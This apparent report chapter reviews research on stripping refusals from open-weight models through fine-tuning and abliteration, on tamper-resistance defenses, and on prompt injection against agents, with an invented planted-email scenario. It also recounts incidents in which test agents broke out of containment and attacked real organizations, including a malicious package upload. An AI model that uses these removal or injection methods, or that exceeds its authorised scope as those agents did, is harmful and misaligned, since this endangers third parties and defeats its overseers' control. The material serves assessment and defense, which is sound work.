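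Thirteen training examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested four open-weight models from different developers (Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Mistral and Gemma 2), each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They sorted harmful questions into 13 categories and trained the models on one example from each. This undid the safety training of every model except Gemma 2, which resisted five of the six training methods but not the sixth. The researchers tested the retrained models on 1,900 harmful questions from other collections, so the models hadn't simply memorized 13 answers.

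TamperBench is the broadest test so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Some had only been pretrained, others had completed the developer's full training, and five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, and six fine-tuned it on harmful data. The last interfered with the model's internal calculations while it was running, without changing the weights. An attacker would try different settings until something worked, so the researchers ran each attack on each model 40 times with different settings and kept the most harmful result.

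They graded the replies with StrongREJECT, an automated measure of whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Scores range from 0 for a perfect refusal to 1 for a detailed, convincing, harmful answer. They also discarded any result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by more than a tenth.

This last rule matters because careless tampering can make a model much less capable. When the researchers dropped the rule, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model this damaged will comply with a request for help making a nerve agent, but its instructions are less likely to work.

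Even with the rule in force, every one of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74. The models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special hardening all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of them had no safety training and others had plenty, but after tampering they were hard to tell apart. The smaller Qwen models showed a modest benefit. For example, the fully trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, while the version with only pretraining averaged 0.84.

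Larger models were no harder to alter. In a smaller set of trials, training on 64 harmful examples raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.86.

TamperBench measures models' willingness to answer and the apparent quality of their answers. It doesn't show that any of these models could help someone build a weapon, and most are probably too small to do so. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, is much more capable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. The paper also reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release to the public.

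The increase from $200 to $1,200 doesn't show that safety training has become six times stronger, because the two figures come from different models and methods. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of several open-weight models and found that refusals were not consistently harder to remove from the newer ones.

Under the three grades introduced earlier, safety training deserves no credit against someone who holds the weights, including a thief who copies them from a hosted model. This is one reason to guard a hosted model's weights closely.

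An assessor can still give an open-weight model's safety training some credit in a particular product. If a hospital runs the model on its own servers, patients who use the hospital's chatbot can only send prompts, and the model's refusals may slow down those who try to misuse it. The refusals give no protection against someone who has downloaded the same model and can retrain or edit it. An assessor responsible for the chatbot may not need to consider that person, but the developer deciding whether to publish the weights does.

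### Why removal costs so little

Pretraining a large model can take thousands of processors and many weeks, but someone can undo part of its training with 13 examples. One reason so few are enough is that the model's dangerous knowledge survives safety training, so the attacker only has to get the model to use it again.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this explanation in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* by getting harmful answers out of models without any fine-tuning. A model that had really lost the knowledge could not have answered so easily. Each of their two attacks exploits a way in which safety training is shallow.

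Refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mostly for the first few tokens. Even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing if someone starts its reply with a refusal. Once a reply has begun to comply, a safety-trained model is much less likely to refuse. Someone who runs the model can therefore write the start of a compliant reply and let the model continue.

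That alone had a fairly small effect in Kuo's tests. On one set of harmful questions, it raised the share answered from 13% to 20% for an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, and from 16% to 37% for a Llama model with 3 billion. The tests used a single stock opening, and a carefully chosen one might work better. Still, the result suggests that shallow refusals in the first few words are only part of the explanation.

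The other attack was far more effective. As a model reads a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers that represent what it has computed from the text. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single pattern in these numbers, which they called a direction. Suppressing the pattern stopped the models from refusing and left most of their other abilities intact, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

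A person with the weights can edit them so that the pattern no longer appears, a technique known as abliteration. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration raised the share of harmful questions answered by the ordinary Llama 3.1 model from 13% to 85% on one benchmark and from 7% to 97% on another.

Those figures somewhat overstate what one edited model would do, because the researchers made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a question as answered if any version answered it. But ten versions, picked in advance using other questions, achieved on average 85% of the full success rate, so an attacker would need far fewer than 96.

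Later research suggests that refusal in some models depends on several directions rather than one. An attacker can still disable refusals if the part of the model that produces them is small enough to remove without damaging the rest.

### Attempts to make removal costly

If safety training is easy to remove because it is shallow, developers might be able to make it hard to remove by training the model differently. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and most use one of two strategies.

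During Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model on harmful data, checks how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the refusals are more likely to survive. SEAM is meant to arrange the weights so that training the model toward harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else, leaving the attacker with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless.

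Hossain and colleagues applied TAR and six similar defenses to each of three models, then attacked the 21 hardened models. No defense withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR did best, but it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks only from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about what random guessing would score on questions with up to ten possible answers. Those models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks.

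The researchers also tried a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. A defense called Booster, tuned to this kind of attack, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the defenses they tuned still allowed a score of at least 0.82.

The weak attack poorly represents an attacker who holds the weights and can train for as long as they like. It is closer to what might happen on a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the length of training and most of a customer's data is harmless. Booster and similar methods could be worth using there, but they don't justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

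Tests by Kuo and colleagues in May 2026 showed that TAR and SEAM, which are designed to resist fine-tuning, can leave models vulnerable to the two simpler attacks, which don't use it. Before abliteration, the 8-billion-weight Llama model protected by SEAM answered at most 2% of harmful questions on each of three benchmarks. Afterward it answered 73%, 96% and 93%. TAR resisted the attacks better, but they still usually multiplied the success rate several times. Across the hardened models, success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

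Kuo and colleagues trained the protected models themselves, and the inventors of TAR or SEAM might have made stronger ones. The tests also counted an answer as harmful without checking whether its instructions would work. Neither limitation much weakens the case against SEAM, since it was designed to leave an attacker with nothing useful, and an attacker who doesn't fine-tune the model never triggers the self-destruction.

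The group proposed simulating abliteration during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. This lowered the success of the group's attacks by 10% to 20%. An attacker can still choose among fine-tuning, editing and combinations of the two, and only has to find one that the developer didn't train against.

Claims of tamper resistance have held up poorly when someone else tests them. According to a review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by independent researchers, the best defenses lasted several hundred steps. An assessor who sees a large number of steps in a model card should ask who ran the attack and whether they tried different settings and methods other than fine-tuning.

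### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by removing documents about biological threats from the pretraining data and training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject than unfiltered ones but did as well on unrelated tasks.

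The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. According to the paper, that is more than ten times what earlier defenses added after pretraining could withstand.

By contrast, 13 examples undid the refusals of three models in Zhang's experiment. If each example was 300 tokens long, the attacker needed about 4,000 tokens, and 300 million is roughly 75,000 times as many. The gap is so large because Zhang's experiment measured the models' willingness to answer, while the other measured their knowledge. An attacker who faces a filtered model has to collect the dangerous material and teach it to the model, and someone who already has that material has less need of the model.

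Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering one of the most durable defenses available for open-weight models. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, so its authors have practical reasons to want a defense that makes open release acceptable, but they still describe important limits to filtering.

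O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. Filtering is therefore weaker for an agent that can browse the web than for a model working from memory.

Tse and colleagues also point out that researchers don't know in general which documents give a model which abilities. Removing texts on how to enhance a virus is fairly straightforward, since few other tasks depend on them. But breaking into a computer takes mostly the same skills as finding and fixing bugs, so a developer that filtered out everything useful to an attacker would probably end up with a model that couldn't program. Deep Ignorance covers biology and models far smaller than today's best, so an assessor shouldn't extend its findings to cyberattacks or to a much larger model without new tests.

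Trying to remove the knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning, has worked much less well. Tse and colleagues describe tests in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned. Like safety training, the unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

Data filtering takes place before or during pretraining, so it isn't safety training in the usual sense, and it doesn't teach a model to refuse requests. A filtered model may try to answer a question about nerve agents and get it wrong. If a developer claims that its open-weight model resists misuse even after tampering, the assessor should find out whether the claim rests on filtered data or on refusals, because only filtering has good evidence behind it.

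### Assuming that the refusals are gone

OpenAI assumed that refusals were fragile when it decided whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's own researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers removed the model's refusals and also gave it further training in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to work as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. They then compared the result with other models.

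The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. In both areas, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities available, but it didn't advance the field much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

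This assessment doesn't rely on the model's refusals at all. OpenAI's researchers examined what a capable attacker could do with the weights after removing the refusals, and judged the risk tolerable. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether removing the refusals costs $200 or $200,000.

The conclusion depends on how well OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker. The test was demanding because they knew the model better than any outsider and had plenty of computing power. But they ran it in 2025, and people who downloaded gpt-oss can still combine it with training methods and tools that didn't exist then. OpenAI also chose o3 as the comparison, so the result won't reassure a reader who thinks o3 was already too helpful to a biologist with bad intentions.

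The method leaves a developer with harder choices when its model fails the test. Suppose a maliciously fine-tuned version is good at designing pathogens. The developer can't point to the released version's refusals, because the test's premise is that an attacker will remove them. It has to filter the pretraining data and train again from scratch, keep the weights private, or openly accept the risk. Tse and colleagues recommend the same kind of worst-case test, and say that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

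### After the weights are public

A developer that has published a model's weights can't patch the copies people have downloaded. It can only publish better weights and ask people to switch. Ordinary companies may switch if they hear about the new version, but someone who prefers the old one can keep it indefinitely.

Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to alter a model, because a professional team can remove its safeguards once and share the result with many people. They also note that running the largest models takes expensive hardware and some expertise, which should keep most casual users from using them.

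A company called Abliteration now handles the hardware too. According to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the Palo Alto startup describes its product as AI that "doesn't say no." On August 31, 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, in the same month that Z.AI announced the model.

Z.AI had been more careful than many developers of open-weight models. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This may have given defenders time to prepare, but it didn't prevent the model's refusals from being removed within the month.

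Abliteration says its model is for offensive security work, red teaming and testing agents, according to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026). Some of that demand is legitimate, because a security tester with permission to attack a client's network may find that a mainstream model refuses much of the work. The company says it removed GLM-5.3's refusals and kept its reasoning, programming and agent abilities. It also says the model won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

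Critics quoted in the report worry about a gray market for jailbroken models and about a US company selling dangerous abilities without oversight. 商傳媒 adds that no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary pre-release safety checks didn't cover open-source models.

A paid service is easier to police than a downloaded file, because Abliteration could monitor its customers and close accounts. But Z.AI has no technical means of making Abliteration do so.

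Where someone already sells a model with its refusals removed, an attacker only needs to buy an account and type a question. In these cases, an assessor should no longer assume that removing refusals is easy for an expert but beyond most people, though that used to be reasonable.

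## Judging safety training in an agent that reads untrusted text

An agent is a model that can act, for example by sending mail, changing files or running code. An outsider can attack an agent just by planting text in something it will read, such as an email, a hotel review or a code comment.

Protecting an agent that reads untrusted text is the use of safety training closest to ordinary computer security, because a stranger is trying to get at the victim's files and passwords. Anthropic warns in its September system card that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

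### One channel for instructions and data

Websites have had a similar problem for almost 30 years. Suppose a site looks up a customer's record by pasting the name a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can change what the database does, and perhaps copy or erase everything in it. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands.

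Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterized query. They send the database a command with a blank for the name, and send the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the text as a name to look up, even if the text is "delete everything".

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C tells security professionals not to expect a fix for language models equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database handles instructions differently from data, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's question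 and the applicant's line as parts of one text.

Chat products mark where the user's message ends and a document begins. But the markers are more tokens in the same text, and they affect the model only because of training.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. The classic example is a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. Engineers can fix a program like that by making it act with the permissions of whoever sent the request. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion instead of hoping to eliminate it. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining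 risk may be a poor use for a language model.

This argument shows that nothing in a model's design guarantees that it will keep instructions separate from data, but not how often a well-trained model confuses them. People also read both with the same eyes, and a recruiter who found "approve this candidate" in tiny print at the bottom of a CV would probably not obey. We need experiments to find out how close training can bring a model to ignoring such text as reliably as the recruiter would.

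### Training a model to rank instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to follow an "instruction hierarchy." The developer's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text returned by tools, such as web pages and files, ranks lowest.

Constructing the examples is much of the work. To teach resistance to prompt injection, the developer plants an instruction in a document and trains the model to reply as if the instruction weren't there. The model also needs examples in which it should follow a lower-ranking instruction because that instruction agrees with a higher-ranking one. Otherwise it might learn to ignore anything phrased as a command, and it couldn't help a user who asks it to set up a printer using the steps on the manufacturer's website.

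SecAlign, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, trains the model by comparing replies. Each training example contains a planted instruction and two replies, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction. According to *AgentArmor* (2025), this training aims to make the model "prefer responding to legitimate instructions rather than injected instructions."

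The training can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks, even when nobody attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) left SecAlign out of its comparison of defenses because models trained this way did badly on the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment with 97 tasks such as managing email and booking travel. The researchers thought the training had weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. Large commercial models don't obviously have this problem, but an assessor should still ask for the success rate on ordinary tasks alongside the attack rate.

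A planted instruction also doesn't have to look like an instruction. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes attacks that use a web page to try to make an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B reveal a secret. Attacks that reframed the request still worked after SecAlign training. A model that has learned to reject text that looks like a rival command may still comply when the text presents the same disclosure as a normal part of the job.

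### What tests of 2026 models found

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results for prompt injection, which improved steeply during 2026. In February, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment but often succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of the June system card, gives much lower success rates for adaptive attacks on coding. The Decoder reports the figures for Claude Opus 5 and results from a Gray Swan benchmark.

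| Model | Test | Attempts or scenarios | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
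| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The February results are a good reason to ask for the number of attempts. They also show that the attempts weren't independent, evidently because some situations were much harder to attack than others. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success more than 99% of the time, but about a fifth of attacks were still failing after 200 attempts.

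The zero for Opus 5 in the browser comes from only 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from training. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against injections in coding, tool use, graphical interfaces and browsers, but the tests included a fallback that users also encounter, in which a classifier blocks a request and routes it to the older Opus 4.8.

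Outside tests are less reassuring about defenses in general. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that adapts its attacks to a particular agent. The program plants text, counts how many times the agent does what the attacker wants, and has a language model guess why the text succeeded or failed and write a better version. The attacker doesn't see the model's weights or know which defense is in use. Many attackers could do this, since someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive.

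The researchers tried this on five models and ten defenses, and found that fixed tests often greatly overstated how well the defenses worked. In the most extreme case, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Five defenses had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, but only one, Progent, remained effective against the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues, using stronger attackers, had already found the same weakness in fixed tests.

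Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests into three types. A user might name both the action and its details ("pay Tom $50"), name the action but leave the details to a document ("pay the bill in this file"), or leave the action open as well ("do whatever Tom's email says needs doing"). Attacks succeeded far more often on requests that left the action open. Ranking instructions by source offers little help with these requests, because the user has asked the agent to take instructions from the email.

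Reco, a security vendor, tested Fable 5 with 431 hostile inputs and ranked it the second safest model it had tested. But the model followed an instruction planted in a customer record, despite being told not to in its system prompt. The strongest models now resist most planted instructions, but anyone who lets a model act on untrusted text has to plan for the times it follows one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

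### Limits that apply to a fooled model

A designer can instead assume that the planted text will succeed and ask what the agent could then do for the attacker.

The oldest answer is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C recommends a version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In this version, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. A stranger who emails a company can't browse its files, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

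Isolation limits what a fooled agent can reach. For example, a coding agent can work on a copy of a project, on a machine that holds no passwords and has no internet connection. Isolation also works within a single product. *CARI* (2026), which surveys these designs, describes IsolateGPT as running each untrusted extension in a separate environment so that a hostile one can't use what the others have.

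Requiring approval makes sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, publishing a document or deleting a backup. Training can have a similar effect if it leads a model to ask before it acts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained a model to write injections and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification, which broke a test that expected it to act immediately. The paper suggests that training models to ask first could be an effective defense.

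Training a model to ask the user before it acts may well help, but planted text can stop the model from asking, so ordinary software should trigger the request. The software should show the user each message's real recipient and attachment, not the model's description of them. Users are the weak point because somebody who approves 40 harmless messages a day will probably approve the 41st without reading it, so designers should require approval only for important actions.

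Progent, the defense that held up in the tests by Ma and colleagues, checks each tool call against a set of rules that determine whether the agent may use that tool in that way. *AgentArmor* adds that Progent writes the rules for each task from the user's request and may update them after seeing what a tool returns. An assessor should look into this updating, because if a model does it, planted text has some chance of influencing the rules that are supposed to contain it.

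### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, goes further by deciding what the agent will do before any model reads the untrusted text. If a user asked an assistant to find the invoice number in Tom's latest email and send it to Mei, the firm's accountant, CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. One model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that gets Tom's latest email, extracts the invoice number, finds Mei's address in the contacts and sends her the number.
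2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches Tom's email and stores it without showing it to the model that wrote the program.
3. To extract the number, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value of the type the program expects.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. The invoice number came from Tom's email, while Mei's address came from the user's contacts.
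5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies that people have written in advance. A policy might allow the assistant to send mail only to an address that came from the user or the contacts. If a step breaks a policy, the interpreter stops it or asks the user.

Now suppose Tom's email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model that wrote the program never reads the order, and the program has no step for forwarding an inbox. The second model reads the order and may be completely fooled, but it can't send anything. CaMeL's interpreter resembles a reference monitor in this respect, because it checks each action and can't be persuaded.

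The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defense. A firm might accept that loss for an assistant that can move money, but not for one that only suggests restaurants.

*The Framing Gap* tested a simpler version, with the same division between a planner and a reader, on the small Llama model whose SecAlign training had let the paper's attacks through. None of the 210 attacks succeeded. That result means more than most zero results in this field because the model that read the hostile page never had access to the secret. The agent still produced a proper summary in nine of ten runs on harmless pages, but the paper acknowledges that this was an easy test of usefulness, since the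 plan for summarizing a page doesn't depend on what the page contains.

### What a plan made in advance can't cover

A model can't plan many useful tasks in advance. An agent fixing a program has to read an error message before it knows what to try next, and an agent working through a to-do list has to read the list. *Learning to Inject* criticizes designs like CaMeL for sacrificing the flexibility that makes agents useful. The requests that CaMeL handles worst are therefore also the ones Ma and colleagues found easiest to attack.

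An attacker can also supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests text that imitates the markers separating one record from the next. A model that reads an email containing such text may treat the rest of the email as a separate, trusted record and accept the attacker's value as the real one. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent with no special defense.

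The researchers tested CaMeL in three forms. Attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time when the two models were separated but data was not tracked. Adding labels and policies lowered this only slightly, to 23.1%. No attack succeeded against the strict form, which also tracks indirect influence.

Indirect influence is easy to miss. Suppose a program checks whether a secret file mentions a merger, then sends a colleague "lunch at 12" if it does and "lunch at 1" if it doesn't. Neither message quotes the file, but anyone who knows the rule can tell from the lunch time whether the file mentions a merger. The strict form applies the file's restrictions to both messages because both depend on the file.

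This caution will sometimes block a harmless message. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the limit Pérez-Acle proved for gatekeepers also applies to rules about keeping secrets.

The strict result also depended on the right policies. The researchers had to extend CaMeL's policies to cover unsafe data in the agent's final answer to the user, and they say that complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a test. A company with 200 tools needs people who understand what each tool can do in combination with the others. If the policies omit something, an attacker can exploit the gap even when the system tracks data correctly.

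None of these designs improves a model's judgment about its own user. If the user asks for help with a weapon, CaMeL will write a plan and carry it out, unless a model refuses or a policy forbids it.

### A hostile message in one inbox

The numbers in this example are invented. Nadia, who runs a small architecture firm, asks her AI assistant to summarize the morning's mail and answer Tom about Thursday's meeting. One message looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains a note to AI assistants. The note claims that the firm's auditor needs last month's invoices sent to an outside address and that the supplier has a new bank account, and it tells the assistant to delete the newsletter afterward.

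**Training alone.** The assistant has full use of Nadia's mailbox, and its developer has trained it to ignore instructions in email. Suppose it still obeys a note like this once in 50 times. The other 49 times, Nadia gets a correct summary, perhaps with a warning about the newsletter. When the assistant obeys, it sends the invoices to the stranger and deletes the evidence, and Nadia's summary mentions a new bank account for the supplier.

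If the attacker sends the newsletter to 1,000 firms that use the same assistant, 20 thefts will succeed on average. If whether a theft succeeds depends mostly on the wording, the attacker can use the successful ones to find wording that works nearly every time.

**Restricted permissions alone.** This assistant has had no training about planted instructions and obeys the note every time. But while it reads mail, it can open only the messages that arrived this morning, and it has no tool for sending or deleting. A separate part of the product sends replies. It can send them only to people already in the conversation, and only after Nadia has seen the text and clicked to approve it.

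The assistant tries to find last month's invoices and then to forward them, but both attempts fail. The newsletter stays where it is, and the log now contains two strange requests. David C advises security teams to look for failed calls like these, because attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right.

Nadia still reads that her supplier has a new bank account. The assistant broke no rule by writing that, since its job is to tell her what her mail contains. If she pays the next bill into the new account, the money will be lost. The note could also have included an instruction to add a sentence to the reply to Tom, and then the firm would have depended on Nadia noticing it in the draft.

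With both the permissions and the safety training, the invoices are as safe as with the permissions alone, because the permissions don't depend on the model's behavior. The false bank account reaches Nadia about one time in 50 instead of every time. For the remaining cases, the firm can have ordinary software show the sender beside each item in the summary, and can require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's payment details.

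Training is most valuable here for protecting the summary, because no permission can do that without making the assistant useless. For the invoices, training is a backup in case someone has set the permissions wrongly.

### When the barrier was missing

Barriers outside the model fail too, usually because someone configured them badly. This happened in 2026 in several tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the models' trained caution didn't make up for the failed barriers.

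On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each test, a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, as is normal in such tests.

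In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

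Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models' behavior, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. By contrast with Mythos 5, it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

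Training can improve this behavior. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what these simulations predict, but is more definite that the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, draws the same lesson from those incidents and an earlier one. In the earlier incident, an OpenAI test agent broke out of its sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar sees all of these incidents as failures of containment that long-established security practice could have prevented.

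Disconnecting the agent isn't always possible, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. A test like that needs a restricted connection, such as one limited to a list of approved addresses by network equipment that the agent can't reconfigure.

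## Choosing the other layers of defense

Restricting an agent's permissions does little to stop a malicious user who needs only the text of a reply, such as someone who asks a hosted chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Against such users, a developer should rely mainly on classifiers that check each exchange and on monitoring that detects people who keep trying. It should also reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for vetted customers. Safety training is a useful backup on the subjects these layers cover, and it may be the main protection on the many subjects that no classifier covers.

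### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from using universal jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" is a list of rules about content, separate from the constitution that guides Claude's behavior. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without safety training writes both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Automated tools translate, reword and disguise them, partly with known jailbreaks, and Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on the results.

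The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the reply as the main model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. This makes up for a weakness of safety training, which may do little to stop a reply that has already begun to comply with a harmful request.

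Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a method that got the model to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, far too many for a real product.

One report seemed to succeed until the researchers traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Layers outside the model can have ordinary software bugs, but engineers usually know how to fix them.

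The researchers then built more lenient classifiers for chemical weapons and tested them against automated jailbreak attempts, including kinds that weren't in the classifiers' training data. Against a safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% with them. The classifiers raised the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. People didn't spend thousands of hours attacking this version, so the results don't show that one system can be both this convenient and as hard to break as the prototype.

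Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the human testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. This gives an unusually direct measure of what safety training adds.

| Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

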